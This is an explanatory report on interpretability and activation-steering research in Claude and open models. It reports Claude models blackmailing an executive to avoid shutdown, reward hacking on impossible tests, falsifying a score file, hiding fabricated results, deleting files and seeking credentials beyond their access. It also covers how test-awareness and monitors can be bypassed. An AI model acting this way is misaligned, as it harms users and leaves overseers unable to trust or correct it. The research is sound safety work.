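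Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the general tendency to say a word with how the concept is used in that prompt. J_ℓ is needed because layers may store information in different coordinates. Suppose an earlier layer of the toy model stored urgency and risk in the opposite order from later layers. The direction for acting over declining would then be (−2, 1) at the earlier layer and (1, −2) at the end. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies W_U directly, so it would use (1, −2) at the earlier layer too and swap risk with urgency. On real models, the logit lens works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for an unspoken intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens direction.

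In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they predict the next token. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, they often include concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues call this band the workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which the brain shares selected information among many specialised processes. They use the term J-space for the activations that a small number of J-lens vectors, typically up to 25, can express. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. The basic lens has no vector for a concept that takes more than one token to write, such as "blackmail".

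### Does the answer follow the swap?

J-lens vectors for related words are not at right angles, so exchanging two of them takes a slightly more general formula than the one for perpendicular directions. Put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V. The pseudoinverse V⁺ finds the amounts c of each vector that together best account for the activation, and σ exchanges those two amounts:

c = V⁺h

h becomes h + V(σ(c) − c)

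If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it afterwards contains 1 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

In the spider example, Sonnet 4.5 has to finish a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. It never writes "spider", but the word shows up in the lens at the middle layers, and swapping its representation for that of "ant" at every token position changes the answer from 8 to 6. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account, uses a scoreboard to illustrate a readout that only records a result computed elsewhere. Changing such a readout would have left the answer at 8.

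Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the true rate behind a measured 70% could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, so the gap between Haiku and the others may be partly chance. Some failures also reflect limits of the J-lens vectors rather than evidence that the model's answer doesn't depend on the intermediate step. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven using the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens did not change the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, but a separate kind of vector built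 for longer words changed it from Russian to German.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in depth than swapping the answer ("8") directly. This suggests that the model reasons from spider to legs. If the swap worked only because the "spider" vector already contained some "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Nanda considers a subtler alternative, in which a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne combines a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrives at Paris in a single step. If so, editing "France" and editing "Paris" should work about equally well. They don't on Claude, in the layers where the intermediate representation matters. He finds the evidence on these questions clear overall, but the two edits were comparably effective on some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, so the one-step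 explanation remains possible for those prompts.

Arithmetic provides a cleaner test because substituting the same number for different intermediate results should produce different answers. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can first get 21, then 42, then 49. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 changed the top answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. A vector that only pushed the model toward one particular output couldn't produce both results. On Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues also edited the intermediates using differences of means, without the lens, and found that each one affected the answer at about the depth where it first appeared in the lens. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

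In the experiment closest to an agent's decision, the model chooses between A and B. The prompt contains a run of past choices ending in A, a statement that the last outcome made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat or switch. The lens shows "repeat" and "continuation" at the end of the happy prompt, and "switch" and "change" at the end of the sad one. Swapping these representations between the two prompts flipped the choice in both directions. Nanda finds this particularly convincing because he sees no good reason for a full stop to carry "repeat" or "switch" unless the model has worked out a strategy and is about to apply it. However, this is a worked example on one pair of prompts, and no success rate is given.

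### One edit, many questions

If the model has one shared representation of France, a single edit to it should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. Replacing "France" with "China" changed all three. A systematic test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials.

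Success rates varied widely by category. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none for number words. They were more likely to succeed when the original concept was strongly present in the lens before the swap. Small numbers may bypass the J-space, or the model may represent them along directions that the lens does not pick out.

Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101, but the extra successes are weaker evidence about ordinary decisions. At double strength, an activation with 3 units of one concept and 1 of the other ends up with −1 and 5, neither of which was in the original. The edit still shows that later layers respond to the direction, but the resulting activation is further from anything the model would compute on its own.

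Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights to find out why one edit can affect the answers to so many questions. Within the workspace band, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying these vectors from one token position to another. When they switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But switching off the same heads cut the model's success rate from 0.54 to 0.09 in a test where they inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model to name it.

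### How little of a probe does the work

A model can represent an intermediate concept in ways other than J-lens vectors, so a successful swap doesn't show that it relies on those vectors in particular. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a probe for each concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each probe into the part that a sum of J-lens vectors can express and the remainder, then swapped each part separately. An earlier experiment, in which the model thinks of an item from a category and then names it, used a similar split.

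| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: target among top five outputs | Two-step questions: target answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| The verbalizable part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the verbalizable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers swapped the remainder but reset the concept's J-space component at every layer and position to its value from an unedited run. The drop from 28% to 6% means the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

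J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make a model output words, so the results in the naming column are less surprising than they look. The definition doesn't explain the two-step column as easily, because there the model never outputs "China" and only uses it to find something else. The verbalizable part also accounted for most of the effect, even though it made up only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

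A difference-of-means vector may therefore point mostly in directions that contribute little to the decision, even when it classifies perfectly. That could be one reason steering tool calls required strengths of 12 or 30, though neither study tests this explanation.

### Present but unused

The most important result for steering is a set of swaps that did nothing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never names, followed by different tasks that all depend on knowing the language. In every task they made the same edit across the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" exchanged for "French", the answers were:

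| Task | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language changed to match the edit on essentially every trial, while its continuations of the text and its search for a foreign sentence barely changed. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so someone who read only the activations would have concluded that the model was using "Spanish" in all of them.

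The edit covered the question but not the passage, so the model could presumably still get the language of its continuation directly from the Spanish text. Even so, the continuation doesn't appear to have depended on the edited representation, because the same Spanish text was present when the edit led the model to name Victor Hugo. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, interprets the result as two routes for the same fact, with the swap disrupting only one. On that reading, a researcher who edited the representation of "Spanish" to control the language of a model's replies would be changing a route that doesn't determine it.

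A second experiment used line lengths. Models that continue a text with fixed-width lines break each line at about the right column, so they must keep some count of characters. When Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and an edit at every position that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46 without the edit and 65 with it. When asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered F without the edit and S with it. This held across eleven passages. So the model can use a quantity without putting it in the J-space, but it puts the quantity there when a question requires it.

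Instructions can also change one representation of a property while leaving another about the same. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" became much stronger in the lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, gave about the same reading as before. Real Python code changed that reading a lot. Two monitors for the same property could therefore disagree on the same text even if both are accurate about what they measure.

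The same representation can make an answer more or less likely, depending on the task and the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a country, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model either to name that country or to name a different one. Ablating "France" in the early workspace layers left performance on the first task almost unchanged. In the second task, it made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, apparently because the model needs the concept in order to avoid it. An equally large edit to another country's vector had a smaller effect. Ablating "France" in the late layers made the answer "France" less likely in both tasks. If "France" were a harmful option that the model was avoiding, removing it in the early layers would make the model more likely to choose it.

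An objection can also be present without changing the model's answer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had ranked lower. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for that option. The researchers didn't edit the "BUT", so it might have effects that the text does not reveal.

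Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, show what the gap between presence and use costs in practice. They wanted to know which attention heads to steer in order to change a whole response, for example from prose to verse. They ran the model on a prompt asking for prose, replaced one head's output with its value from a prompt asking for verse, and computed:

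effect = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

Both probabilities are for the prose prompt with the head replaced. They steered the heads with the largest effects and compared them with heads chosen because a linear probe could read the concept from them. For refusal in Qwen-14B, steering with a difference of means succeeded 46% of the time with heads chosen by effect, 20% with heads chosen by probe and 25% with heads chosen at random, averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads. The probe's choices were no better than chance there, but on OLMo-13B the probe's heads did slightly better at refusal (58% against 55%), and with one steering method they did much better at verse on Qwen (45% against 20%).

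### Removing the J-space over fourteen tasks

Swaps test one concept at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of the model's processing depends on the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They left in place the vectors for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. The widest ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to close to zero. On ordinary text, the model's next-token predictions changed much less at most positions.

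They then ran fourteen tasks. Performance on five barely changed even under the widest ablation: multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, two-step questions, translation and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same school maths problems, answered either directly or with written working. Performance fell much less with written working, presumably because the text stored intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

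Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues largely agree in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, noting that both the swaps and the ablation leave routine abilities intact. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuroscience theory behind the study.

The format of the tasks may account for some of the pattern. All five of the robust tasks let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, while most of the fragile ones require it to produce something new, where small errors can accumulate. MMLU and the trivia questions both test stored knowledge, but performance held up only on MMLU, which lists the possible answers. General damage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Gurnee and colleagues compared the ablation with random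 directions for two-step accuracy and next-token prediction, and the swaps show the same distinction with much smaller edits. But the distinction between automatic and flexible tasks is only a loose guide to new ones, and Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict in advance whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. Someone would have to run the test to find out whether an agent uses it when deciding whether to delete a file.

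The J-lens adds uncertainty because its vectors only approximate the model's own directions for concepts. Ablating a vector therefore removes only part of the concept, and subtracting more of the vector to compensate also subtracts more of the error. Nanda expects the lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for reading representations.

### Removing the suspicion of being tested

One experiment applied ablation to a decision that matters for safety. In a test that Anthropic has also used to study emotion steering, Claude works as an email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down that day. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't blackmail the executive, but readouts of its activations early in the prompt include "fake" and "fictional". It might be behaving well only because it represents the situation as a test.

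Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens of this kind, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", and ablated their directions throughout the workspace layers. They ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without it. With the ablation, the share of rollouts whose reasoning included a statement that this was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180 (7%).

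In the other 167 rollouts the model still declined, usually reasoning that blackmail would be wrong whatever situation it was in. The representation of being tested therefore influences the decision, but most of the good behaviour doesn't depend on it. A 7% rate is still serious for anyone who relies on such tests. If the rollouts are treated as independent, zero in 180 would normally suggest a true rate below about 2%, and people relying on that result would have missed a tendency that appears when the suspicion is removed. The researchers chose the 28 tokens from readouts on the same six prompts, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

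Nanda is more hesitant about this result than about the two-step questions, because ablating the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake". In a long sampled response, what the model has already written shapes what it does next, so the edit might work by suppressing words rather than by removing a belief about the situation. He suspects that banning those words from the output would also have greatly reduced the stated awareness. He still expects some real effect, because unedited rollouts that never mentioned a test also contained no blackmail.

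The unedited rollouts give that last argument some support. About 52 of the 180 did not state that the scenario was a test, and none of those contained blackmail. If leaving the words out were enough to produce blackmail 7% of the time, about four of the 52 should have contained it, and the chance of seeing none would be around 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the model left the words out on its own in those runs and may still have represented the scenario as a test. A better control would ban the 28 tokens from the output, leave the activations unchanged and count the blackmail attempts. Ablating 28 unrelated words would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the activations in general.

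A related edit used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many learned directions called features. One feature was active on hoax science papers and on the blackmail prompt, and the J-lens mapped it to the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing this feature reduced stated awareness from 28 of 50 rollouts to 10. This measure counts only what the model wrote, so Nanda's objection fully applies.

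The researchers also used steering runs from the earlier study of natural language autoencoders, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked through six sets of evaluations. The steering direction came from pairs of prompts that framed the same content as a test or as an ordinary conversation. Steering toward "test" raised a J-lens score for evaluation awareness on all six sets, and steering away lowered it. This makes it more likely that the two methods detect the same thing, but the score is also computed from the activations, so a change in it doesn't show that the model's behavior changed.

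Anthropic has not tested most of its audit findings from the lens by intervening on the model. The system card released with Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case where the model left out fabricated search results without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues later found "fake" and "injection" in its activations at those results. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed false values into a score file. These readings suggest why the model acted this way, and Nanda rates the lens highly as a source of such hypotheses. But the lens showed "Spanish" just as clearly when the model wasn't using it, so confirming these hypotheses would require a swap or an ablation on the same transcripts.

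## Steering emotion representations in an agent

Steering that changes a single answer may have little effect on an agent that reasons for hundreds of words before it acts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues tested steering on whole rollouts. They built vectors for emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added them to its activations while the model handled company email, wrote code and answered users. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. The "desperate" vector is a direction computed from stories about desperate people.

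### Building the vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write twelve one-paragraph stories for each word on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m_e is the average for emotion e, its vector is:

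v_e = m_e − (average of m over all 171 emotions)

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction, but the researchers found that the vectors still sometimes responded to features of a text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions along which those activations vary, enough to cover half the variance. They then removed each vector's component along those directions, as ablation does with an activation.

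This removes variation that also appears in neutral text, but not confounds that occur only in the emotional stories. If characters in the "desperate" stories tend to face deadlines and unpaid bills, the vector may partly represent those circumstances.

The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rises from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model replies. The vectors also represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, regardless of whose it is. The "desperate" vector is highly active when the model reads an executive's plea to keep an affair quiet, and it rises again when the model plans its own next move. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a separate representation of a speaker's lasting emotional state but didn't find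 a convincing one.

### Stated preferences

The first causal test used 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The researchers asked the model to choose between the two activities in every ordered pair, 4,032 pairs in all, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activation along some emotion vectors while the model read an activity correlated strongly with that activity's score (0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile").

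They then added a vector to the tokens of half the activities and repeated the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an alternative would win about 77% of them after steering with "blissful" and 15% after steering with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the correlation between how well a vector predicted preference and how far steering with it moved preference was 0.85.

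That is better evidence than a successful probe or a successful edit alone, because the readings predicted the results of the edits. But the 35 vectors are not independent tests. The main axis of variation among the emotion vectors runs from negative to positive, so a single good-to-bad direction that affects the model's choices could produce much of the correlation. The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of an activation. And the test measures the model's stated preferences, which may not match its behavior.

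### Blackmail and impossible code

The main behavioural test is the blackmail scenario from the previous section. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In one version of the scenario, with the vector added or subtracted at a twentieth of the typical activation length, the blackmail rates were:

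| Steering | "Desperate" vector | "Calm" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Added (+0.05) | 72% | 0% |
| None | 22% | 22% |
| Subtracted (−0.05) | 0% | 66% |

Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives 22% as the rate across a suite of scenarios, whereas the paper reports it for this one, so the two accounts differ on how broad the result is. A measured 0% is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% if each figure comes from 50 rollouts, the number the researchers ran per prompt in a related analysis.

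Going from 22% to 72% multiplies the odds of blackmail by about nine. As in the toy model, the same steering may change the rate much less when one choice is already far more likely than the other. In a scenario with a 1% baseline, multiplying the odds by nine would give a rate of only about 8%.

The second test used seven coding tasks with unit tests that no legitimate solution can pass. The model can admit this or "reward hack", which means passing the tests with a trick that defeats their purpose. As the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the reward hacking rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. Steering with "calm" over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. Most individual tasks followed this pattern, although their baselines differed.

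In one task, the model has to write a function that sums a list faster than Python can. The test lists happen to be evenly spaced, so a formula gives the right total almost instantly. Without steering, the model used this trick 30% of the time. It used the trick every time with "desperate" added or "calm" subtracted at a strength of 0.05, and never with the signs reversed. In one steered rollout, the function checked only the first ten elements for even spacing, so it would have returned a wrong total, without an error, for a list that became irregular after them.

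General damage to the activations does not easily explain an effect that changes gradually with steering strength and reverses when researchers subtract the vector instead of adding it. Damage would be more likely to push behaviour the same way in both cases.

### Complications for control

Steering with the other emotions has less orderly effects. Blackmail peaks when "angry" is added at about 0.025 and declines at higher strengths. At 0.1 the model is so hostile that it emails the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Strong steering against "calm" often has the same result. A developer who tracked only the blackmail rate might mistake this decline for an improvement in safety.

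The effects also don't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduces blackmail. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increases it, and the steered model writes few of the moral reservations it usually includes even when it does blackmail. A developer choosing a vector by its name would probably have predicted some of these results wrongly, though they make sense in hindsight.

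Adding "calm" lowers both blackmail and reward hacking, but it also makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Adding "happy" or "loving" also increases sycophancy. Subtracting any of the three reduces sycophancy but makes the model harsher. In one test prompt, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. The unsteered model disagrees politely and suggests sealing a dated painting with a witness. With "loving" added at 0.1, it tells the user that their gift is profound. With "calm" subtracted at 0.1, it swears and orders the user to see a psychiatrist. So a setting chosen to make an email agent safer could make the same model a worse adviser. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a balanced emotional profile, or find a way to separate warmth from sycophancy, rather than simply push toward positive emotions.

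Steering can also change a model's behavior without changing its tone. When the researchers subtracted "calm" on the list-summing task, the model used many capitals in its reasoning and openly asked whether to cheat. When they added "desperate", it cheated just as often, but the transcript they examined read as composed and methodical. A monitor that looked for signs of distress in the text would have missed the cheating, though a reviewer could still have caught it by comparing the code with the task. The researchers suggest using the vectors as monitors, so that a spike in "desperate" triggers closer checks.

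Results from another Claude model make adding calm as a general policy look even riskier. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked the model to delete. The researchers took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue from there. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration, paranoia or character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, positive-emotion representations were also more active just before a destructive command.

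The two sets of results may be compatible. In the email scenario, blackmail requires a plan, which the model works out in writing under time pressure, so a vector that damps that reasoning could prevent it. A careless delete command comes from too little reasoning, so the same damping would do harm. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the effect of "calm" depends on whether the likely failure in a task comes from scheming or from haste. Oddly, *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) found that both "calm" and "desperate" produced gains in an agent that solves hacking puzzles, while reversing "calm" at one layer lowered the score by 71% relative to the unsteered agent.

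Steering along a direction can have opposite effects at different strengths, even when the direction's meaning seems obvious. The same system card describes a feature for "unsafe and risky code". In an episode where Mythos Preview searched for credentials it had no access to, both adding and subtracting this feature reduced the searching. Subtracting it led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means, while adding it led the model to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount made the bad action more likely, but adding more made the model refuse. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness, so weak steering primes the action and strong steering triggers a refusal.

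### What the vectors may really stand for

The original study assumes that the model represents each emotion as a single direction, which its researchers warn may not suit blends of emotions or a link between an emotion and a particular character. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, quotes the original researchers as uncertain whether the vectors "capture all or only the emotion concepts we intend". They also caution that invented stories may favour stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion, and that details may vary with a model's family, size and training. They say that many other representations are surely involved in blackmail and reward hacking.

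Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, thinks the problem of confounds goes deeper. A story about desperation is also a story about someone running out of options. The model may represent the situation, and the "desperate" vector may pick up only the part of it that people describe in emotional language. On this view, steering works only when the emotional and situational descriptions match. One argument for this is that adding "desperate" produced cheating without visible desperation. That seems weak, because a representation can plausibly affect a choice without affecting tone. The Mythos results are better evidence. Steering with "paranoia", an emotion, has the same effect as steering with "perfectionist", a trait, which would make sense if both shifted the model toward treating the situation as one that calls for care.

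The dispute matters for monitoring. Mythos Preview sometimes concealed its rule-breaking, and the system card analyses those episodes with other tools but reports no emotion readings for them. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on those episodes. If the probe readings stay flat while features for concealment are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the behaviour that developers most need to catch.

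### Replications on open models

Several groups have rebuilt the emotion vectors on models that anyone can download. Hollowell regenerated all 205,200 stories with Sonnet 4.5 and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a base model with no training as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with nine stories per emotion. Both studies compared the two main axes of variation among the vectors with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is).

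| Study | Model | Match with valence | Match with arousal | Steering tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | yes |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | no |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | no |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | no |

The last two rows somewhat overstate the results because they use the best layer and the better of two story collections. Valence still replicates well, but arousal is less consistent. With stories written by Apertus, neither small model scored above 0.21 for arousal, and Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated because it appears only with the full list of emotions and only in later layers. Valence is strongest in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B but almost absent from the first half of Apertus-8B, so always steering two-thirds of the way through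 the layers would not suit both models.

This geometry is weak evidence about how the model makes decisions, because some of it is already present in the meanings of individual words, as the original researchers had expected. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token lookup table, which is applied before any layer runs.

Two other replications support the basic findings. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, recovered the emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and their correlation with the model's preferences. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found a dominant valence axis in a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. None of these four studies tested blackmail or reward hacking. The closest test is in *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post that a forum's automated filter rejected. It covered one small model and relied on AI judges that often disagreed.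 Steering with a mix of "calm" and "confident" raised cheating in one scenario and lowered it in another. The blackmail and reward-hacking results, which matter most for reliability, therefore still lack a solid replication outside Anthropic.

### Saying and doing: the risk-taking study

The preference test measured what Claude said, while the blackmail test measured what it did. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether one vector reliably changes both in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two tasks from psychology. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, earning points until it hits a losing card. In the other, it decides how far to pump a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one on general personality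 and one on willingness to take specific risks.

They built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families. Some came from instructions for the task, such as to flip as many cards as possible. Some came from the model's own choices, by comparing activations on card layouts where it took many cards with layouts where it took few. The rest came from descriptions of a risk-taking person or from broad personality profiles that never mention risk. For each vector they read the model's answer probabilities with the vector added and with it subtracted, then divided the difference by the typical size of the same difference for random vectors:

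effect = (answer at +α − answer at −α) / (standard deviation of that difference for random vectors)

An effect counted only if it exceeded the average random effect by more than 3.5 of these units. The median effects were:

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 33.4 on the risk questionnaire, 6.9 on the personality one |
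| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests and in none of 40 behaviour tests. Steering with them made the models describe themselves as risk-takers, but the models played the games as before, even under stronger steering. Vectors from the model's own choices changed how the models played but not how they described themselves, and a vector built on one game kept only 7% of its effect on the other. Even for behaviour alone, the methods don't seem to have found a vector that controls risk-taking in general in these models.

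The task-instruction vectors seem to be the exception because they moved both, but a shortcut could explain much of their effect on behaviour. In both games a riskier choice is also a larger number, so a vector that means "pick a bigger number" could be mistaken for one that means "take more risk". Kocielnik and colleagues computed twelve directions for shortcuts of this kind and removed them from the steering vectors. The task-instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, too little to pass the threshold at any dose, while the own-choice vectors kept 74%. The emotion study had the same confound problem, but here the researchers could identify the confound and subtract it.

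The directions that move behaviour and the directions that move self-report are almost at right angles. When the researchers removed from one kind of vector everything it shared with the other, it kept 92% to 102% of its effect. They could therefore combine a behaviour direction B and a self-report direction S at will:

v = (1 − β)B + βS or v = (1 − β)B − βS, rescaled to length one

Under positive steering, the model's self-reports and behavior moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. Under negative steering, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model). Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model report caution while it takes more risks, which would mislead an audit based on questionnaires.

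The effects shrank much more when the researchers removed other families' directions from the activations at every layer than when they edited the steering vector. Vectors that start out separate may therefore pass through some of the same later processing, although that shared processing could just be whatever the model uses to produce a numerical answer.

The emotion vectors had large effects on Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, even though they too came from descriptions of people, and vectors from such descriptions changed only self-report in the risk study. Claude may link descriptions to behaviour more closely than a model with 8 billion parameters does, or emotion may differ from risk in this respect. The tasks also differed. The risk study read single decisions from answer probabilities, whereas Claude wrote out its reasoning before acting, and a vector that changes the reasoning can change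 the action through the text. Steering Claude on one-token decisions, without letting it reason first, would help to separate these explanations.

### From influence to regulation

For "desperate" and "calm", the evidence of influence is strong. Whether these representations regulate the decision is less clear.

The best evidence that emotion representations regulate the model's decisions comes from rollouts without steering. The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. Versions with higher "desperate" activation before the reply began tended to produce more blackmail, and those with higher "calm" activation tended to produce less. But the activation before the reply depends only on the prompt, so the 300 rollouts give only six data points for this comparison. A prompt that leaves the assistant fewer options could raise both the "desperate" activation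 and the blackmail rate without one causing the other.

Subtracting "desperate" reduced blackmail from 22% to zero, but this doesn't settle whether the representation normally regulates that decision. Unlike ablation, subtraction would also have changed decisions in the toy model if applied to the number that stayed at zero on every real input. A more direct test would set the "desperate" component to the level it usually has on harmless email, then count blackmail attempts. It is also unclear whether a dose of 0.05 is within the range that real prompts produce, because the study gives natural activations in standard deviations across transcripts and doses as a fraction of activation length, so the two can't be compared directly.

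Finding out how the vectors behave on other tasks requires more scenarios, not more rollouts of the same ones. Suppose "calm" increased reward hacking on one coding task in five and decreased it on the rest. Seven tasks chosen at random would all show a decrease about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The Mythos experiments have already found a setting in which calm-like vectors make behavior worse, which matters for an agent that deletes files as well as reading email.

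## Trials of steering as a remedy, compared with prompting and training

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude to learn what its emotion representations do, and the results were good or bad depending on the vector and the task. Other researchers start with a known fault, such as false answers or endless repetition, and try to fix it by editing the model's internals. Whether such an edit is worth using depends on the alternatives, because it may improve on the unedited model but still do worse than adding a sentence to the prompt, training the model briefly or changing a setting.

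### False answers and invalid arguments

The best-known early attempt is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues published in 2023. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, kept the few dozen heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted the output of those heads toward the "true" side as the model wrote. On Alpaca, an early chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made the answers more truthful but less helpful, because a model can avoid false statements by declining to comment.

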